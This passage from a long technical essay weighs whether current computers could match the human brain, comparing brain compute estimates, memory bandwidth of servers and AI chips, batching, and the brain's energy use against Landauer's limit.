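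It isn't clear that image classification makes up a definite share of the visual cortex's work, as Carlsmith's estimate requires. In mice, neurons in the first visual area of the cortex also respond to the animal's own movements, so the area is not simply an image classifier. Carlsmith repeats a colleague's question about what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He takes the result as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not far too low, and it is hard to conclude more from it.

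### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication instead. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how quickly a supercomputer can search a huge random network by following links between points. If neurons are the points and synapses are the links, each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge. With 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, this gives the brain 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings, Sequoia, reached about 23 trillion.

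To convert the brain's estimated communication speed from traversed edges per second (TEPS) to floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), AI Impacts compared the two measures in eight leading supercomputers and found 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. At that ratio, the brain's communication corresponds to 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' communication figure overlaps with the mechanistic method, because both multiply synapses by firing rate, although AI Impacts describes it as a relatively independent complement to estimates of the brain's computation. The main difference is that it uses 500 to 600 operations per signal, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. That ratio reflects how engineers balanced computation and communication in eight particular machines. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that Nvidia's V100 graphics chip moves data at least ten times as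 fast as the brain does. If the chip's arithmetic is similarly ahead, the brain needs no more than 1e14 FLOP/s, which is much lower than AI Impacts' figure. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate closely and gives them little weight.

### Where Carlsmith comes out

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gives a less than 10 percent chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and they are consistent with a probability of around 40 percent that the requirement lies between those two figures, a millionfold range.

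Matching 1e15 FLOP/s would take about 12 of Byrnes's gaming PCs, 1e17 about 1,200, and 1e21 about 12 million. A single server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can perform more than 1e16 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. So one existing machine is fast enough if Carlsmith's central guess is right, but not if the true figure is at the top of his mechanistic range.

### Reasons to expect a higher figure

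The best evidence for a higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. In simple models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In real dendrites, inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can reinforce one another, and a branch can produce spikes of its own.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure this complexity in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They took a detailed computer model of a large cell from the rat cortex, fed random signals into its synapses, and recorded when the simulated cell fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. They needed a network of five to eight layers to predict it accurately. A network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the simulated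 cell's NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage.

Working from a 2020 draft, Carlsmith calculates that a seven-layer version of the network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict one neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 2e21 FLOP/s, and he thinks it unlikely that the brain's work requires that much. But the team was predicting a simulated neuron rather than a living one, and it presented the network's size as an upper limit because a smaller network might do as well. Forecasters also use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, and Carlsmith points out that needing a powerful machine to predict something doesn't make that thing a powerful computer.

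In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the earlier network had millions, by building in slowly fading memories and a simple version of the cell's branches. If each parameter requires about two operations per millisecond, a neuron needs roughly 2e7 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the earlier figure. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses. Applying this figure only to the 20 billion or so neurons of the neocortex gives about 4e17 FLOP/s, just above Carlsmith's range. This is a rough calculation, and human neurons may require more operations than rat neurons. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev's two co-authors, reported in *What Makes Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Functionally Complex* (2024) that human cells were significantly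 harder to imitate, mainly because of their larger and differently branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors.

There is also a general argument that dendrites can't add much computation. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy before he co-founded Anthropic, pointed out that dendrites branch like a tree, so a neuron can't have more branches combining signals than it has inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one operation each and then applies a threshold that takes ten, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the number of operations rises only about tenfold. But this calculation covers only one pass through the neuron. If a program must recompute every branch a thousand times a second, while spikes arrive only occasionally,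 the branches could still multiply a spike-based estimate by 100 or more.

Other kinds of signalling probably matter less. Neurons release neuropeptides, molecules that drift through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells behave. They clearly affect what people do, but they spread slowly, and releasing a single packet can take around 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also take part in some computation. In zebrafish, certain glia track whether the animal's efforts are working and make it change its behaviour if they are not. But the brain has only about as many glia as neurons, so if both take the same amount of computation to model, including glia would at most double the total. Carlsmith is less sure about electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a program might have to update them at every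 time step. If so, they could account for most of the computation unless they are about a thousand times rarer.

Estimates are far higher when the aim is to emulate the brain in detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model of the average activity of groups of neurons needs 1e15 FLOP/s, a network of spiking neurons 1e18, a model of the cells' metabolism 1e25, and a model of single molecules 1e43. Most attendees at a workshop on emulation, who were hardly a random sample, thought that the necessary detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, a range of seven orders of magnitude.

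*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates how much computing power less detailed simulations need to update each component at regular time steps. Modern graphics chips could handle the brains of a roundworm and a fly, while a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of them. A human brain would need a cluster on the scale of Colossus, xAI's giant data centre in Tennessee. That estimate divides each neuron into only five compartments. The report also cites a human-scale model from 2024 that ran on 14,000 graphics chips. Adding detail takes more computing power. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, each made up of many compartments. It ran slower than real time on Fugaku, a supercomputer capable of about 4e17 FLOP/s.

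None of these simulations can do a person's work, and more computing power alone wouldn't change that. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still didn't know enough about what each cell does, and he didn't think a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle.

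### Reasons to expect a lower figure

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and removes most of its extra margin. He uses 1e14 synapses, since he doubts the higher count, and thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. He also allows just one operation per signal. In one model he finds plausible, dendrites do little more than simple logic, such as firing if two particular inputs are both active, which would take much less than one operation per signal. He arrives at 1e14 FLOP/s, which he calls a very conservative upper bound, and compares it with the 8.3e13 FLOP/s his gaming PC can do.

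He thinks the true figure is even lower, because a program that matches the brain does not need to simulate neurons, just as a laptop can multiply numbers without simulating a pocket calculator. He guesses that this would save a factor of 100, but says he is not justifying that number. Taken literally, the guess would lower his estimate to about 1e12.

Carlsmith tries the same idea on machines whose real capacity is known. A V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors, and its clock ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual rate of about 1e14. Carlsmith's other example is the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that ran at about one megahertz. Enthusiasts simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster, and the simulation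 ran at only one kilohertz, about a million times slower than the host computer's clock.

Such examples show that counting parts at too low a level overestimates the operations needed. They don't show by how much for the brain, because nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole multiplication circuit. Applying them to the brain also assumes that somebody can find an efficient version of what it does. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502 processor in 2017, they found interesting patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processed information. They had complete access to every transistor, which no neuroscientist has for the cells of a brain.

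There is also some direct evidence of redundancy in brains. The activity of neurons in neighbouring groups of thousands often varies together, so about ten numbers describe most of it. Neurons are noisy, and a brain may need many of them to represent reliably what a computer can store as a single number. If a program could work with those few numbers directly, even 1e13 FLOP/s might be more than it needs. Carlsmith says this is the first thing he would have investigated with more time. But a description that captures the activity in a limited set of laboratory tasks may leave out what the animal needs for other tasks.

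### Why none of these figures is a minimum

All of these estimates start from a brain or from a program that does part of a brain's job, so, like the count of bricks in Carlsmith's bridge analogy, they can show how much computation is enough but can't rule out a method that needs less. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer can do it in one operation. In a less trivial case, Christiano has argued that a program can play chess far better than any human with much less than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, since superhuman chess seems to take a network with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

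Evidence for a minimum number of operations has to come from the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thinking onto a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. One critic replied that processing live video takes a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than a 286 can manage. This is a lower bound, but it is tiny compared with 1e15 operations per second and applies only to a machine that has to see. Nobody has a comparable calculation for science or engineering. Christiano expects that the brain uses most of its resources on some tasks and that its method for them is close to the most efficient possible. If so, the minimum for the full range of human work could be close to the brain's figure, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

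Nobody may ever find a program that needs only the minimum amount of arithmetic, so the argument about existing hardware depends in practice on how much the first good programs need and how far people can then improve them. Byrnes thinks the most likely way for his estimate to fail is that researchers miss a principle the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with scale, and still have not found it years after they first reach human-level AI. The program would then need far more than 1e14 FLOP/s, even if he is right about the brain.

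## Whether one computer can reach its memory fast enough

A server with six terabytes of RAM satisfies premise 5, but its processor must fetch each number from memory before a program can use it. A synapse both stores a strength and applies it to the signals that pass through, so a brain doesn't have to move its memories to use them. Conventional computers keep memory and arithmetic on separate chips, an arrangement that the University of Edinburgh's *Neuromorphic Computing* dates to the 1940s. AI programs use so much memory that they overload the link between the two, a problem engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck.

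The problem has grown because chips have gained arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Jacob Cannell's estimate that the graphics chips of 2022 could do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. The ratio was close to one for much of the era of ordinary processors, and it is about 900 in NVIDIA's newest rack of AI chips. A commenter under *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* attributes the imbalance to geometry, because arithmetic units fill the area of a flat chip while data has to cross its edge. A chip twice as wide therefore has room for four times the arithmetic units but only twice the connections.

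### Reading six terabytes

The graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC has 24 gigabytes of memory, separate from the PC's RAM, and reads it at one terabyte per second. At that speed, reading six terabytes once takes six seconds. Reading all six terabytes ten times a second would require 60 terabytes per second, and reading them a thousand times a second would require 6,000.

Both rates correspond to real kinds of program. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional model uses all its parameters for every token, so ten readings a second produce ten tokens a second, somewhat faster than people talk. A brain simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond needs a thousand readings a second. One computer engineer applied that rate to the 2.5-petabyte estimate of the brain's memory and concluded that simulating one brain would need 1.25 million of NVIDIA's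 A100 chips. His arithmetic is right, but the 2.5-petabyte estimate is unreliable, and a program can skip synapses that receive no spike.

The servers that hold the most memory use ordinary processors. According to Kingston's *AMD 4th Generation EPYC Processor Platform “Genoa”*, one processor of that generation supports up to six terabytes. It has 12 memory channels at 38.4 gigabytes per second each, so reading all six terabytes takes at least 13 seconds. Some servers have too few slots for that much memory, and one of Lenovo's single-processor models holds at most three terabytes. For its 2026 processors, AMD advertises up to 1.6 terabytes per second each, about twice the figure for Intel's Xeon 6. The top model draws 600 watts. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* reports that AMD planned to launch that model in the last quarter of 2026. Two of these processors with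 three terabytes each would need 1.8 seconds to read all six.

AI accelerators, which include high-end graphics chips, have much faster memory but less of it. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* describes a server with eight accelerators, 2.3 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 160 terabytes per second, which draws about 24 kilowatts. NVIDIA lists 2.1 terabytes for the previous generation's HGX B300, so neither system can hold six terabytes.

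A full rack of accelerators can reach its memory fast enough. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 accelerators with 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. NVIDIA lists the memory's bandwidth as 1,400 terabytes per second, down from 1,580 in its preliminary datasheet of June 2026. If a program spreads six terabytes evenly over all 72 chips, the rack can read them about 233 times a second. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* provides 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack. A brain uses less than 25 watts, so the rack needs more than 9,000 times as much power. Reading the six terabytes a thousand times a second would take five racks and about a megawatt.

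| Machine | Fast memory | Bandwidth | One reading of six terabytes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's gaming PC (graphics card's memory) | 0.024 TB | 1 TB/s | Does not fit | Several hundred watts |
| Server with two 2026 AMD processors | 6 TB (assumed) | 3.3 TB/s | 1.8 seconds | 1.2 kW for the processors alone |
| Server with eight Rubin accelerators | 2.3 TB | 160 TB/s | Does not fit | 24 kW |
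| Three of these eight-accelerator servers | 6.9 TB | 480 TB/s | 0.013 seconds | 72 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 0.004 seconds | About 227 kW |

These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and they ignore the time that linked chips spend exchanging results. Even at these speeds, the single server in the original argument can hold six terabytes but can't read them once a second. The hardware that can read them ten times a second is a rack or a group of linked servers. NVIDIA markets the rack as one supercomputer, so whether it counts as "one machine" depends partly on the definition.

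Engineers can also put memory on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits, which makes the memory much faster but takes up space on the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip has only about 500 megabytes of this memory, so holding six terabytes would take about 12,000 chips.

### Compact storage or fast storage

Byrnes thinks one terabyte per second is plenty because he estimates the memory needed from what a mind knows, not from its number of synapses. If a mind holds at most ten gigabytes, a gaming PC can read all of it 100 times a second. He has no tight argument that this is enough for thinking at human speed, but he considers it very likely. A mind at his revised limit of 100 gigabytes could be read only ten times a second and wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes. Byrnes says he had already left room for errors of that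 size. A single Rubin accelerator could hold 100 gigabytes and read them 192 times a second, so his figures still allow for a very small machine, though perhaps not a gaming PC.

Byrnes also argues that a mind doesn't consult all its memories at every moment, and that most are probably dormant until a current thought points to them. In his example, Alice shows Bob a painting and asks whether it reminds him of anything. It doesn't, until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade. Then he sees the resemblance immediately. If Bob's brain checked every memory against whatever he was looking at, he wouldn't have needed the hint.

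This is a good reason to doubt that a program must read everything many times a second. But a program saves bandwidth only if it can find the relevant memories without reading the others. Search engines do this with an index, which also takes up memory. Nobody knows how large an index a human-level program would need, or how often the program would have to consult it.

In a reply under Byrnes's essay, Cannell accepted 1e14 signals per second as a reasonable estimate for the brain, but argued that a graphics card can't process them at anything like its advertised speed. Graphics cards reach that speed when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, meaning tables with few zeros, and most entries in a table of the brain's connections would be zero. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) also lists the restriction to dense operations as one of the two main constraints on graphics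 chips, along with low bandwidth relative to arithmetic. Cannell estimates that even within a local patch of cortex, at least 90% of possible connections are missing. A dense simulation would therefore have 1e15 entries, and updating them 100 times a second would take 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the number of real signals per second.

Skipping the zeros avoids useless arithmetic, but the program then has to record where each connection leads. A full address takes nearly five bytes, which is more than the connection's strength needs. The program can shorten these addresses if most connections are local, though it still has to read them.

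Running only one brain poses a further difficulty, because the card uses each connection's strength for only one signal before it has to fetch the next. Cannell allows about one byte of bandwidth per operation, so 1e14 operations per second require 100 terabytes per second, or the bandwidth of 100 cards like the one in Byrnes's PC. One of the eight-accelerator servers in the table has more bandwidth than that.

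Cannell's hundred cards would have enough bandwidth but far too little memory. At 24 gigabytes each, they hold 2.4 terabytes, while 1e14 synapses at one byte each take 100 terabytes, enough to fill five Vera Rubin racks. Cannell suspects a typical synapse stores less than one bit. If so, the synapse strengths would take less than 12.5 terabytes and fit in one rack, provided the addresses took little space.

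Cannell's more general objection is that Byrnes can't assume both a small memory and a small amount of computation. He gives an example from computer graphics. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a program has to use all the network's parameters to find the colour of a single point. If the program stores a million points in a tree instead, the data takes up more space, but it can find any point in about 20 steps. Cannell thinks the brain is like the tree, because it has a great many synapses but few are active at once. If so, a compact version of the same knowledge would need much more arithmetic.

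Byrnes tests this against GPT-3. If the brain's bulky storage saves arithmetic, the brain should need far less arithmetic per thought than a language model does. He assumes that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex. At 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that comes to 3e12 operations. He puts one step of GPT-3, including the calculations for learning from it, at 3e11 operations, a tenth as much. That figure is about right for running the model, but learning would roughly triple it, so GPT-3 would still need only about a third as much arithmetic as the brain. The comparison is weak evidence because it equates a step that produces one token with a human thought.

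Byrnes also doubts that a program would need to represent each synapse. He wouldn't be surprised if ten neighbouring synapses on one dendrite worked together as a single connection, and if the brain repeated that group in ten neighbouring columns of cells. A program could then replace 100 synapses with one connection. This is speculation, but if it were right, the program would need one card instead of Cannell's hundred.

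Cannell's criticism lowered Byrnes's confidence a little. Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC from early 2023 is enough, and his 2024 notes mention that memory bandwidth might be a huge constraint after all.

The dispute depends on how many bytes a human-level program must fetch from memory for each second of thought. Measuring such a program would settle it, but none exists, so researchers can only test the trade-off between memory and arithmetic on existing models. They could compress a model and check how much more arithmetic it needs to perform as well as before, especially at learning unfamiliar tasks. If it needs only a little more even when highly compressed, Byrnes is probably right.

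So far the evidence is mixed. Cannell says that no circuit is efficient at both computation and compression, but quantisation is a counterexample. Storing parameters in eight bits instead of sixteen halves the memory and bandwidth they need, often with little loss of ability and no additional multiplications. But AI developers increasingly build models that have more parameters but use only a few of them at a time. These models use more memory to reduce arithmetic, which is the trade-off Cannell describes.

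### Reading only part of the memory

These models, called mixtures of experts, divide their parameters into many blocks (the experts), and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The machine still has to hold every expert in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but it only reads the ones in use.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. A six-terabyte program that used the same proportion of its parameters would read 192 gigabytes per token. The server with two AMD processors could then produce up to 17 tokens a second, compared with about one every two seconds if it had to read all six terabytes for each token. This is the best case for the original argument, since an ordinary large-memory server would be fast enough to hold a conversation. It would be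 much slower at difficult work if the program reasoned in writing before answering, as many current models do, because ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take about ten minutes.

Mixtures of experts suit existing hardware better than the brain's pattern of activity does. An expert is a large block of parameters, which a program can read in one long run and multiply as a full table of numbers. Memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a program that needs single bytes from scattered places throws away most of what it fetches. It is unknown whether a human-level program can divide its knowledge into large blocks and still use only three percent of it at each step.

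### Why one mind uses a large machine poorly

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* uses the example of a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters, running on 20 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips can do in 0.05 milliseconds. Reading the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy only 0.2 percent of the time. Extra arithmetic units would not help a single user, because each token depends on the ones before it and the model has to generate them one at a time.

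With many users, the chips can fetch each parameter once and apply it to everyone's text, which is called batching. In the same example, 100 simultaneous users raise utilisation to about 20 percent, though real systems do worse. The gains eventually shrink because the chips also have to read a separate record of each user's conversation. Someone who ran such a model alone at a reasonable speed might pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a large service. A service that needs 1,000 simultaneous users needs about 144,000 users in total if each person uses it for ten minutes a day.

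Batching works less well for mixtures of experts, because different users need different experts. A comment under the same essay quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as reporting that OpenAI regularly processed more than 4,000 requests together but that each expert received only about 500 of them. A single user gets the full benefit of reading fewer parameters, but the arithmetic units still sit idle because they use each parameter only once each time it is read.

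Low utilisation also changes the comparison with Carlsmith's estimates, which assume adequate bandwidth. The server with eight Rubin accelerators has a far higher peak speed, but a program that does two operations per byte can get only 3.2e14 FLOP/s out of it, less than a third of Carlsmith's central guess of 1e15. The same program would get 2.8e15 from the full rack, about 7e12 from the two AMD processors and 2e12 from the gaming PC. If Carlsmith's central guess is right, one mind that uses each byte only once per reading needs a rack.

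A single mind can use some of the arithmetic capacity left idle by slow memory access. Image processing reuses the same parameters across a whole picture, and a program working on a hard problem could follow many lines of reasoning at once, fetching each parameter once for all of them. This helps more with work that is easy to do in parallel, such as exploring a hundred possible chess moves, than with a long proof in which each step depends on the last.

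Running many copies of the same mind on different jobs would use the hardware much better, as long as the copies share their parameters. That may be difficult for a machine that has to keep learning. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* lists continual learning in real time, from a single stream of experience, among the main constraints on brains. If each copy learns by changing its own parameters, the copies gradually diverge, and the machine has to fetch each one's parameters separately. Developers could keep a shared core and store only the changes for each copy. With ten gigabytes of changes each, 100 copies would add one terabyte to each full read of a six-terabyte core. If each copy changed most of its parameters, batching would barely reduce the amount of data read from memory.

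## What the brain's power use does and does not show

A program determines only how many operations a computer performs, and the energy each operation takes depends mostly on the chip. People who reason from the brain's 25 watts often overlook this when they blame bad software for the gap between a brain and a 227-kilowatt rack of AI chips.

### The brain's energy budget

Researchers measure the brain's energy use by tracking its consumption of glucose (blood sugar) with PET scans and its blood flow with fMRI scans, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). An adult brain burns roughly 120 grams of glucose a day, and each gram releases about 16 kilojoules, which comes to about 22 watts. That is about 20% of the body's energy use, while the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight. In infants, the brain's share of energy use is closer to half.

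Thinking hard adds little to the brain's power use. A review by Jamadar (2025) estimates that an active task raises it by only about 5 percent above its resting level, or roughly one watt.

How the brain divides this energy among its tasks is less certain. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites an estimate by Peter Lennie in which neurons use 28 percent to maintain their resting voltage, glia use 10 percent for the same purpose, and spikes take 13 percent. Releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry signals across synapses takes about 1 percent. Nearly half goes to everything else a cell has to do. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) cites an older estimate by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, who worked from rodent data and attributed 80 percent to signalling.

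In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) divide the cortex's energy use between communication and computation. They define communication as moving information without changing it, as the optic nerve does, and computation as a neuron combining its inputs into an estimate or prediction, which it expresses in the timing of its spikes. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives figures of 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. A still earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), gives 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of communication to computation of just over 20. The split therefore depends on how the energy is counted, but communication uses far more energy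 than computation in every version.

The brain's power use does not show that a 0.1-watt computer could do the work of the cortex, because neurons can't compute anything until signals reach them, and delivering those signals also takes energy. Computers also need energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures from NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, and colleagues. Adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 65,000 times as much.

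### Operations per joule

The power a program's arithmetic needs equals the operations it performs per second divided by the operations the chip can do per joule. Better software reduces the operations needed, but on a given chip it can do little to increase the operations per joule, except by using numbers with fewer bits, which take less energy to process.

A convenient round figure for current AI chips is 1e13 FLOP per joule. That is fair for 4-bit arithmetic, but it is nearly twice the 8-bit rate and about ten times the 16-bit rate. NVIDIA rates its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which draws 227 kilowatts, at 3.6e18 operations per second with 4-bit numbers, or 1.6e13 per joule. At 8-bit precision, the same rack does about 1.3e18 operations per second, or 5.5e12 per joule. A server with eight of the previous generation's Blackwell chips does roughly 1e12 per joule at 16-bit precision.

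| Operations per second | Power at 1e13 FLOP per joule (about 4-bit) | At 5.5e12 (8-bit) | At 1e12 (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10 W | 18 W | 100 W |
| 1e15 (Carlsmith's central guess) | 100 W | 180 W | 1 kW |
| 1e17 (top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range) | 10 kW | 18 kW | 100 kW |

If Byrnes is right about the number of operations needed, the arithmetic could take less power than a brain uses. His gaming PC wouldn't be that efficient, since its graphics card does only about 2e11 operations per joule at 32-bit precision. Four bits may also be too few for a machine that keeps learning. Cannell cites research in which networks needed five to eight bits per parameter to learn well, although they could run with fewer.

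The number of operations the brain performs per joule depends on what counts as an operation. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts each signal at a synapse as one operation and gets about 2e13 per joule, which is better than most AI chips. It assumes 20 watts, 0.7 spikes per second and 500 billion synapses, but the last number must be a slip for 500 trillion, because the calculation doesn't work otherwise. With 100 trillion synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 25 watts, the result is only 4e11 to 4e12, and the Rubin rack is more efficient than the brain. If each signal counts as 100 operations, as in Carlsmith's high estimate, the brain is again more efficient.

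These comparisons make the chips look more efficient than they are, because the brain's figure includes the energy used to access its memories and the chips' figures mostly don't. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that energy for a graphics chip running a network the size of a brain, with 1e15 bits of parameters. The bits have to travel about three centimetres from memory to processor, which takes about 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre. Reading them all once takes 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain has to send only its neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses.

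For six terabytes, the same calculation gives 14 kilowatts at 100 readings a second, or 1.4 kilowatts at ten. Both are far more than the 10 watts for arithmetic in the first row of the table. Software can reduce this power use by reading less of the memory or by sharing each reading among many copies of a mind, but the distance between memory and processor depends on the hardware.

### Landauer's limit

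Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of operation, erasing information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM (not the psychologist who estimated human memory), worked it out in 1961. Erasing a bit sets it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. This reduces two possible states to one, so the memory's entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. If they are at temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

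At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to:

- Energy per erased bit: 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97e-21 joules
- Erasures that 25 watts can pay for: 25 ÷ 2.97e-21 = 8.4e21 per second

Carlsmith's energy-based method converts bit erasures per second into operations per second by assuming that every operation erases at least one bit. For a 20-watt brain, this gives a ceiling of about 7e21 FLOP/s. Sandberg gets 1.6e22 erasures per second for the same 20 watts, but only because he uses 1.3e-21 joules per bit, which is less than half the correct value. A realistic operation erases more than one bit. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers and discarding the originals erases about eight, so 25 watts could power at most 1e21 such additions per second.

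This ceiling is a poor estimate of how much the brain actually computes. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes near Landauer's limit. He notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert also expects an estimate based on the limit to be much too high. The physicist Jared Kaplan, also speaking to Open Philanthropy, compared the ceiling to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still found it a useful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

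By some estimates, the brain uses far more energy than the physical minimum. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) calculated that a neuron uses more than 100 million times the minimum, and attributed 99.998 percent of the energy to communication within the cell. Sandberg instead uses a simple model neuron that loses about one bit of information with each spike. With 100 billion neurons firing once a second, the brain would erase 1e11 bits per second, which requires only 3e-10 watts, about 11 orders of magnitude less than it uses. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it depends on a model neuron much simpler than a real one.

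A more basic objection is that the limit caps how many bits the brain erases, which isn't strictly a cap on the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate a brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank accepts the cap on erasures, but he thinks some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible, which would let them compute without erasing much. He also doubts that FLOP/s is the right unit for this work.

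### Is the brain close to a practical limit?

Cannell thinks the relevant minimum energy is much higher than Landauer's. Heat makes a switch that uses only Landauer's minimum fail about half the time. By his figures, using 0.1 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules) lowers the error rate to about one in a hundred, and using one electronvolt, about 50 times Landauer's minimum, lowers it to one in 1e25.

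He then models a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use that much energy to pass on a bit. He calculates that all the brain's fibres, carrying ten bits per second each, need about one watt, or a tenth of that if the signals can be less reliable. Synapses add another 0.1 to 1 watts. Cannell treats them as analog multipliers, which represent a number by the size of a noisy flow of charged particles, and estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. He assumes the brain uses ten watts, so he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

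In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger DaemonicSigil disputed each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable switch needs a lot of energy to hold its bit, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. An 8-bit multiplication doesn't have to be analog, and a digital one could take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The remaining obstacles are engineering difficulties, which a future inventor might overcome.

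Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of each bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. With that qualification, the two positions are compatible, because the brain can use a hundred million times more energy than Landauer's limit and still be hard to beat with any technology people know how to build.

The wire model is doubtful even for conventional computers. Cannell's strongest evidence for it is that it predicts about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at one volt, close to what real chips use. But a physicist in the comments showed that the ordinary formula for charging a wire gives almost the same number, about 70, without using Landauer's limit. The two disagree at lower voltages, such as a tenth of a volt, where the ordinary formula gives 0.7 femtojoules and Cannell's model about 10. Byrnes, who also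 has a background in physics, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that losses in chips could fall much further than Cannell allows, though he didn't think the risk from AI depended on this.

The argument about existing hardware also doesn't depend on how close brains are to a practical limit. How close they are affects how much better future chips can get, and Cannell raised the subject mainly to argue against sudden leaps in AI. But if he is right, the brain's low power use comes largely from its physical design, which a program running on ordinary chips can't copy.

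### One brain and a data centre

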